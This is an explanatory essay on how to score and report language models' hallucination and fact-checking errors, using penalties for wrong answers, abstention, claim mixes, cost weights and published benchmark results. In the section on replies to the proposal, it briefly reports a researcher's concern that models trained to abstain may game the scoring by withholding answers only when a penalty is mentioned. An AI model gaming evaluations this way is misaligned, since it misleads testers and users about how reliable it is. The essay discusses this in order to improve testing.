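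The other half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A fact that appears only once in the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* nevertheless states that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, calls them inevitable in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*. The two statements are compatible if Vempala means models straight after pretraining, which the proof covers, because later training can teach a model to withhold answers.

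The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question, along with a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, and 9 for a target of 0.9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2.

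In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They compared four models with versions of the same models that answered each question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. The table gives each model's average score per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

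| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty for errors, the check raised every score. Kalai and colleagues use this to argue for stating the scoring in the question, but the middle column shows the same reversal when the scoring isn't stated, so the penalty alone was enough to cause it. Stating the scoring also raised the scores of the models without the check, most of all Grok 4, which suggests that they adjusted their answers to the scoring.

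The four plain models did not adjust enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

### Replies to the proposal

That last result also illustrates an objection from Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, she warns that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not useful either. With a penalty of 3, such a model would score zero and rank above four frontier models. That ranking is right, since at those stakes giving no answer is better than giving a bad one, but a buyer would also need the rate of verification failure to see that the model answers nothing.

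Another reply is that training models to abstain may not produce honest abstention. Gutschick (2026), in *AI is designed to hallucinate*, reports a comment in *Science* by Hao Peng of the University of Illinois that models trained to say "I don't know" are likely to "game the system". A model might, for instance, learn to withhold whenever a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a confidence target when they question a chatbot, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A tester could look for gaming by running the same claims with and without the stated penalty.

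Gutschick also objects on commercial grounds that users will leave a chatbot that admits ignorance for one that gives a definite answer. He offers no figures, but each "I don't know" may hurt the company more than it hurts the user, and a company that sets $w$ by its own losses will build a model that withholds too rarely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* places more of the blame on training than on tests. It argues that models learn to guess by predicting trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), which would make new leaderboards an indirect remedy. But Vempala told IBM that changing pretraining to penalise "I don't know" less than other wrong predictions could have undesirable side effects.

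The proposal needs one change for a stance test. Using a single target means counting false acceptance and false rejection as equally bad, but the medicine example needs two thresholds. Subtracting each penalty in that example from 1 gives a scoring rule, which a tester could print in the prompt: a right verdict earns 1 point, "cannot determine" earns 0, accepting a false claim loses 3 and rejecting a true one loses 1.

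### Improbable but unsettled

Everything so far assumes that the claim can be verified. The claim that Shakespeare wrote exactly 40 letters in 1599 can't be. Forty is one of many possible numbers, so a model might reasonably give the claim a 2% probability. With the costs from the medicine example, the cost rule then gives "reject", but the correct label is "cannot determine". The table uses invented probabilities to show where the rule's answer differs from the correct label.

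| Claim | $p$ | Stance by the cost rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bissau is in Congo. | 0.02 | Reject | Reject |
| Shakespeare wrote exactly 40 letters in 1599. | 0.02 | Reject | Cannot determine |
| Shakespeare did not write exactly 40 letters in 1599. | 0.98 | Accept | Cannot determine |
| A town's water is contaminated (no test results yet). | 0.6 | Withhold | Cannot determine |
| A true claim about a town that the model barely knows | 0.6 | Withhold | Accept |

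No choice of penalties can fix this. The claims about Bissau and the 40 letters have the same $p$ but different labels, and any rule that depends only on $p$ must treat them the same way.

The model needs to estimate something else, namely what the evidence would show. Let $q_T$, $q_F$ and $q_U$ be its probabilities that the named evidence shows the claim to be true, shows it to be false or settles it neither way. If an unsupported verdict costs $u$ and withholding on an unverifiable claim costs nothing, the expected costs become

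$$\text{accept: } a\,q_F + u\,q_U, \qquad \text{reject: } r\,q_T + u\,q_U, \qquad \text{withhold: } w\,(q_T+q_F).$$

Take $a = 4$, $r = 2$, $w = 1$ and $u = 2$. For the 40 letters, a model might set $q_U$ at 0.97 and $q_F$ at 0.03, in case a record turns up that rules the number out. The expected loss is then 1.94 for rejecting and 0.03 for withholding. For Bissau, with $q_F$ at 0.98 and the other two at 0.01 each, it is 0.04 for rejecting and 0.99 for withholding. The rule now gives the right stance on both. *CATWAY* has a similar structure, with four possible states and three actions, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

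*Three-Way Decisions-Based Conflict Analysis Models* (2019) uses separate measures for acceptance and rejection instead of a single scale, and makes no commitment when the conditions for both or neither are met. The claim about the 40 letters would meet neither, because nothing supports or contradicts it. Allen and colleagues' separate prompts for verification and refutation work in much the same way.

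### A bet on truth or a report on evidence

Under the rule based on $p$, a stance is a bet on whether the claim is true. Easwaran's account is of this kind, since he values evidence only as far as it leads to true beliefs. Under the labels in a three-way test, a stance is a report on what the evidence shows, which is closer to Clifford's view.

There is a good case for betting on the likelier answer. A person who asks whether the mayor has a secret twin probably wants to hear "almost certainly not". Even if no public record settles the question, "cannot determine" would make the rumour sound like a real possibility. People also need probabilities in order to act, and a model that withholds on every claim without a record leaves out much of the information it has.

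The case for reporting on evidence is that improbable things happen. Before January 2026, the capture of Nicolás Maduro on any given night was very unlikely, so ChatGPT's denial was arguably a reasonable bet for a model with no later data and no search. The fact that somebody was asking about a capture made it more likely, but perhaps not by enough to change the bet. However, a user who reads "that didn't happen" will naturally assume that the model has checked. Reporting on evidence prevents this misunderstanding, and it also keeps the model from rejecting true claims about obscure towns.

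Reporting what the evidence shows still requires some judgment about probability. *AVeriTeC*'s annotators could call a claim refuted if the records made it unlikely enough, as with the vaccination figures from the day before. Somebody has to decide how unlikely is enough, and *FEVER*'s stricter annotators would have set a different threshold.

Both standards are reasonable, so the instructions have to state which one applies. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that if the confidence target is unstated, no single model is best in general, because each answers as if a different target applied. The invented model B rejected 26 unverifiable claims. If those claims were improbable and B was judging whether they were true, rejection may have been the best guess for all 26, even though all were scored as errors.

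For a report on evidence, the prompt could read: "Does the supplied evidence show that this claim is true or false? If it shows neither, answer 'cannot determine', even if you think the claim very unlikely." For a bet, the prompt should give the costs or thresholds and ask how likely the claim is to be true. A tester could put both questions to a model to see whether it can tell them apart. Its stance on the 40 letters should change from "cannot determine" to "reject", and its stance on Bissau should stay the same.

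## Why a single error rate misleads, and what to report instead

Even when everyone agrees on which stances are wrong, an overall error rate depends on how many claims of each kind the test contains. The invented models A, B and C tied at 26.7% because their test had equal numbers of true, false and unverifiable claims, and with most other mixes they would not have tied.

### How the claim mix decides the ranking

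Let $m_T$, $m_F$ and $m_U$ be the shares of true, false and unverifiable claims in a test, and $e_T$, $e_F$ and $e_U$ the shares of each kind that a model gets wrong. The aggregate error rate is

$$E = m_T\,e_T + m_F\,e_F + m_U\,e_U .$$

The error rates describe the model, while the shares are the proportions of each kind of claim in the test. In each of the last three columns below, one kind of claim makes up 80% of the test and the other two make up 10% each.

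| Invented model | $e_T$ | $e_F$ | $e_U$ | Mostly true | Mostly false | Mostly unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% |
| B | 40% | 12% | 28% | 36.0% | 16.4% | 27.6% |
| C | 38% | 40% | 2% | 34.6% | 36.0% | 9.4% |

Each model ranks first once and last once. Someone advertising any of the three could choose a mix in which that model ranks first, while reporting every answer accurately.

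A rough idea of the mix of claims is often enough to choose between two models. Model A has a lower overall error rate than model B when more than 37.5% of the claims are true, and a higher one when fewer than about 28.6% are. The split between false and unverifiable claims matters only when the share of true claims is between those figures. A model with lower error rates than the others on all three kinds of claim would have the lowest overall error rate whatever the mix.

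### How costs decide it again

The aggregate error rate also treats all errors as equally harmful. To drop that assumption, let $r_{ks}$ be the share of claims of kind $k$ on which the model takes the wrong stance $s$, and $c_{ks}$ the cost of that error. The average cost per claim is

$$L = \sum_k m_k \sum_s c_{ks}\,r_{ks},$$

which equals $E$ when every cost is 1. The shares and the costs are multiplied together, so doubling the cost of every error on false claims changes the ranking in the same way as doubling the number of false claims.

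The next table again uses 100 claims of each kind and applies two invented sets of penalties. The first is the set used earlier for advice on medicines. The second is for a research desk where an editor opens the source behind every verdict. The editor catches a wrong verdict in a few minutes, but has to do the whole search when a verdict is withheld.

| Use | False acceptance | False rejection | Verification failure | Unsupported verdict | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
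|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 184 | 139 | 92 |
| Research desk | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 96 | 105 | 154 |

The order reverses completely, although A's lead over B at the research desk is small enough to be chance.

### NewsGuard's two fail rates

NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average "fail rate" of leading chatbots had doubled in a year, but also reported that a broader fail rate had dropped from 49% to 35%. Both statements are correct because the first rate counts only answers that repeated a false claim, while the broader rate also counts non-responses. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share of non-responses fell from 31% to zero.

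All of the claims were false, so a non-response is usually a verification failure. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points as the chatbots gave more verdicts, both right and wrong. Debunks rose by 14 points, from 51% to 65% of answers, and repeated falsehoods rose by 17 points.

Whether this made chatbots better depends on how harmful a non-response is. If it does $k$ times as much harm as a repeated falsehood, the total harm is $18 + 31k$ for 2024 and 35 for 2025. The two are equal when $k$ is about 0.55, so the chatbots got worse if a non-response is less than about half as bad as a falsehood. NewsGuard seems to share that view, since it led with the rise in false claims. But The Decoder also quotes the company's criticism that the old habit of refusing to answer "left users in the dark", which supports a higher $k$.

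The choice of months matters too. These are the published results, with debunks for the two Augusts worked out from the other columns:

| Edition | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked | Broader fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 40% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
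| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The figures for the first edition come from IDM's *NewsGuard Launches AI News Misinformation Monitor*. Measured from that edition, repeated falsehoods rose by only five points and debunks rose by 24. Between July and August 2025, repeated falsehoods rose by 15 points, nearly as much as in the year from August to August. NewsGuard suggests in its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) that July's good result may reflect a month with less breaking news. The amount of breaking news could affect any other month's result too, so comparing two single months gives weak evidence of a trend. The fall in non-responses is more convincing because the share fell in each of the last three editions in the table.

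Each chatbot answers 30 prompts per edition. Euronews (2025) describes the August 2025 set as ten false claims, each in a neutral wording, a leading wording that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious wording meant to get around safeguards. The published rate is therefore an average over both claims and wordings. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the malicious prompts because propagandists use chatbots this way, which is fair. But a chatbot that declines to write propaganda has probably done the right thing, and the broader fail rate would count its reply as a failure. Reporting a separate rate for each wording would solve this.

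They would also make NewsGuard's results easier to compare with others. The chatbots that NPR tested in July 2026 debunked about three-quarters of the narratives, compared with 65% in NewsGuard's audit of August 2025. But NPR, unlike NewsGuard, used no malicious prompts, so the higher figure may not reflect progress.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, the most recent rate NewsGuard has announced publicly. The announcement omits the share of non-responses, so readers cannot tell whether the improvement since August came from better answers or from chatbots again leaving more questions unanswered. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten more claims in May 2026, but those results are available only in a report that readers have to request.

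### When false items are rare

Scientific conferences have begun to screen papers for references that a language model made up. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, used an automated checker, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and reported that the checker raised a significant number of false alarms. The share of fabricated references in a test of such checkers can be very different from the share in real papers, where most references are genuine.

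*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides 2,526 references for testing systems that check references. Some are genuine, and others have faults such as an invented title, swapped authors or the wrong conference. About 54% of the references used for the main results are faulty. If the claim under test is "this reference is correct", flagging a genuine reference is a false rejection and passing a faulty one is a false acceptance.

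Kim and colleagues published the two rates in the left-hand columns below. The aggregate error rates follow from them by arithmetic, as does the share of flags that are right, which is called precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)\,R},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of references that are faulty, $D$ the share of faulty references that the checker flags and $R$ the share of genuine ones that it flags.

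| Checker | Faulty references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Aggregate error, 54% faulty | Aggregate error, 2% faulty | Precision, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 31% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 37% | 69% | 3% |

Claude makes far fewer errors than Gemini on the test, but far more when 2% of references are faulty, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference. The two models have the same error rate when about one reference in five is faulty.

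Suppose a conference has 1,000 references to check, 20 of them faulty. Gemini would find about 10 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 genuine references. Claude would find 18 and wrongly flag 158. DeepSeek would also find 18, but it would wrongly flag 688, so it would save the organisers little manual checking. The choice between Gemini and Claude depends on whether finding one more faulty reference is worth about 12 more false alarms. The aggregate error rate doesn't help with that choice. A program that never flags anything would have an error rate of 2%, lower than all three models.

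Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a checker is usable depends largely on the share of genuine references it flags, since a person has to review each flag. That is right for a conference with few reviewers, but an author checking a bibliography of 40 references would get only about seven flags from Claude, and could reasonably care more about the share of faulty references it finds.

The arithmetic is reliable only if genuine references in real papers are as easy to judge as those in the test, which was built mostly from papers published between 2021 and 2023. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of the genuine references in the main set but 75.9% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. A new mix of claims can therefore change the error rates, so a tester who expects recent references should measure the rate on those.

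The ranking of systems also depends on what counts as faulty. Four of the fault types describe a real work with wrong details, such as a paper cited with the wrong conference. These are errors, but perhaps not fabrications. When the researchers rescored flags on these four types as false accusations, a different system came first.

### What the common summary measures hide

Testers can use several standard measures instead of the aggregate error rate, but three of them barely distinguish the models on the full invented test of 300 claims.

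| Measure | A | B | C | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | The type of error, and the effect of the claim mix |
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | The type of error |
| Macro-F1 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.736 | The direction of error, and part of the effect of the mix |

Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on true, false and unverifiable claims. It stays the same when the mix of claims changes, so it is useful for comparing results across tests. But it is the accuracy a model would have if each type made up a third of the claims, and few users face such a mix.

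Macro-F1 is the average of three scores, one for each stance, that combine the stance's precision with the share of relevant claims correctly assigned to it. Many people use it because it gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. It still depends on the mix of claims because precision does. In the mostly unverifiable mix, A's macro-F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.55 even if A treated each kind of claim exactly as before.

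F1 for a single class can even reverse the ranking of two models. Kim and colleagues report an F1 on faulty references of 0.727 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.627 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But DeepSeek scores 0.268 and Gemini 0.473 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of a two-way table. F1 leaves out the genuine references that a checker correctly passes, so a model that flags nearly everything can still score well.

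Indices that penalise wrong answers, such as the one Kalai and colleagues propose, show more about guessing, but their results depend on the size of the penalty. Whoever designs such an index must also decide how to score unverifiable claims, for which withholding an answer is correct and should presumably earn credit. Most published indices avoid this problem by using only questions that have an answer.

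### One name, several denominators

"Hallucination rate" is probably the most common name for the share of wrong answers, but its denominator varies between papers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide them by the questions a model did not get fully right, including those it declined. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants with memory, does nearly the same but detects refusals by searching for certain phrases. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, "hallucination" means answering when the model should have abstained, which is closest to an unsupported verdict.

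The choice can change which model looks better. This table uses the 200 verifiable claims from the invented test:

| Measure | Divided by | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | all claims | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Wrong verdicts | all claims | 12% | 13.5% | 2% |
| Wrong verdicts | all verdicts given | 13.0% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Wrong verdicts | claims without a right verdict | 60% | 51.9% | 5.1% |
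| Right minus wrong verdicts | all claims | 68% | 60.5% | 59% |

B gives more wrong verdicts than A, 27 against 24, and fewer right ones, yet it has the lower hallucination rate as Jackson and colleagues define it. Their rate is the share of wrong verdicts among the claims a model does not judge correctly. A judges more claims correctly, so its 24 errors are a larger share of the rest. The rate is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong, which is in the third row.

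*When Should LLMs Abstain?* gives an identity that connects the second and third rows. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals coverage (the share of questions answered) multiplied by the error rate among those answers. For C, coverage is 63% and the error rate among its verdicts is 3.2%, which gives 2%. If a tester publishes coverage and either rate, readers can work out the other.

How withheld answers are counted can change a rate even when everyone agrees on the formula. Kim and colleagues also tested their own checker, which looks up references in databases and leaves 14% of them undecided. It finds 82.0% of faulty references if undecided references count as passed, and 99.2% if they are left out.

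### Different leaders for the same answers

Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their test has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. The main score is

$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partially correct and $a$ withheld. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

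In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36% accuracy, ranked first on the main score with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth of 36, a weakness in the score that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

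The three measures have continued to disagree as models have improved:

| Standings | Highest main score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Grok 4.20 (17%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (44) | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| October 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) | Claude Fable 5.1 (68%) | Gemini 4 Argon (4%) |

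The rows come from the April, September (*AA-Omniscience*) and October (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026) editions of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. The October edition drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has a rate of 1% because it declined or half-answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. That doesn't make it reliable in the usual sense. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is more impressive, but it too left many questions without a correct answer. Its main score was not among the top three, so it can't have been above 46. With that score and a 4% hallucination rate, Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

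We can also estimate the other two leaders' results from the October figures. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and withheld or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon leads on the main score because each wrong answer subtracts one point. If the penalty were less than about 0.54 points, Fable would lead. That lower penalty might well be acceptable to a student using the model for quiz practice, but not to a lawyer looking up a deadline.

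Other tests show the same pattern. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks models about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an accurate description 38.8% of the time, so accuracy alone would rank them as equals. But Llama was wrong in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often.

Google DeepMind (2025) averages four factuality tests into one FACTS score, on which Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. In one of these tests, models answer factual questions from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 got 55.7% of those questions right overall and 64.3% of the ones it attempted. It declined to answer 13%, so it was wrong on about 31% of all the questions, which neither accuracy figure shows directly. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%.

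### When one number is justified

A single number is still useful for some purposes. Ranking models requires one, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a model's developer rewards or penalises each answer. A company deciding whether to release a model also has to reach a yes-or-no decision eventually. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, including AA-Omniscience, into a single general Intelligence Index. In its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company argues that this index gives a more useful comparison of language models than any other existing measure.

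Reporting a single number also makes it harder to pick the most flattering result. In October 2026, three models could each be ranked first on AA-Omniscience, depending on the score used. If the publisher names one main score in advance, it is harder to present the other two models as winners. A pooled rate is also more precise because it is based on more claims. For each of the invented models, the 95% interval around the aggregate rate runs from about 22% to 32%, while the interval around B's false rejection rate runs from about 17% to 34%.

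These arguments support choosing a number carefully, but they do not favor the plain aggregate error rate over a score with stated weights. The number should use a claim mix that resembles the intended use and error weights written down before anyone sees the results. Its publisher should also show whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to both. Kim and colleagues did part of this by recalculating precision with 1% to 5% of references faulty, and the order of the checkers hardly changed. For the invented models, varying the claim mix and weights would show that no general ranking exists.

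Release decisions probably need limits on specific types of error as well as an average. In an average, an excellent record on unverifiable claims can offset a dangerous rate of false acceptance, just as C's caution offset its verification failures. A developer could require that false acceptance stay below 5% and verification failure below 20%. B would meet both limits, and C would fail the second. B would still deny a quarter of true claims, so a developer who cared about that would need a third limit.

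Training is the hardest case because a model will adapt to whatever the reward leaves out. A reward that ignores withholding on verifiable claims encourages the model to withhold, and one that counts only right answers encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Even if the reward is one number, the developer should keep measuring all nine outcomes on claims outside the training set.

### A reporting template

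A published three-way test should let readers recalculate the result for their own purposes. Six items are enough for that:

1. **Conditions:** the evidence and its cutoff date, the exact prompt, whether the model could search, and the date of the run.
2. **Full table:** counts for all nine outcomes, with refusals, missing stances, contradictions and technical failures in separate columns.
3. **Rates by claim type:** each rate with its denominator in words.
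4. **Claim mix:** the shares in the test, and the shares expected in use if anyone has estimated them.
5. **Costs:** the cost of each error behind any combined score, and who chose it.
6. **Intervals:** the uncertainty around every rate, allowing for claims that are related.

A model's error rate can change with the prompt and the date of the test. In a small experiment by Kim and colleagues, changing only the wording of the prompt shifted the share of genuine references a model flagged by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same name and on the same test. NewsGuard warns that anyone who repeats its audits weeks later will probably get different answers.

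For the invented model B, the third and sixth items would look like this:

| Error | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | 2 of 100 false claims | 2% | 0.6–7.0% |
| False rejection | 25 of 100 true claims | 25% | 17.5–34.3% |
| Verification failure, true claims | 15 of 100 true claims | 15% | 9.3–23.3% |
| Verification failure, false claims | 10 of 100 false claims | 10% | 5.5–17.4% |
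| Unsupported acceptance | 2 of 100 unverifiable claims | 2% | 0.6–7.0% |
| Unsupported rejection | 26 of 100 unverifiable claims | 26% | 18.4–35.4% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when errors are few. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ claims, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

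Error rates from small tests have wide confidence intervals. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of NewsGuard's prompts and Gemini in 16.67%. Each model was given 30 prompts, so these rates represent three errors and five. The interval runs from roughly 3% to 26% for Claude and from 7% to 34% for Gemini, so the test cannot show which was better. Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, but zero errors in 30 answers is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

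The true uncertainty is larger still, because the 30 prompts cover only ten claims. If Claude always gave the same answer to all three wordings of a claim, its three errors would amount to one wrong claim in ten, and the interval would run from about 2% to 40%. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole claims, with all their wordings, when calculating the interval. When two models answer the same claims, the tester should also compare them claim by claim and calculate an interval for the difference, because a claim that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.
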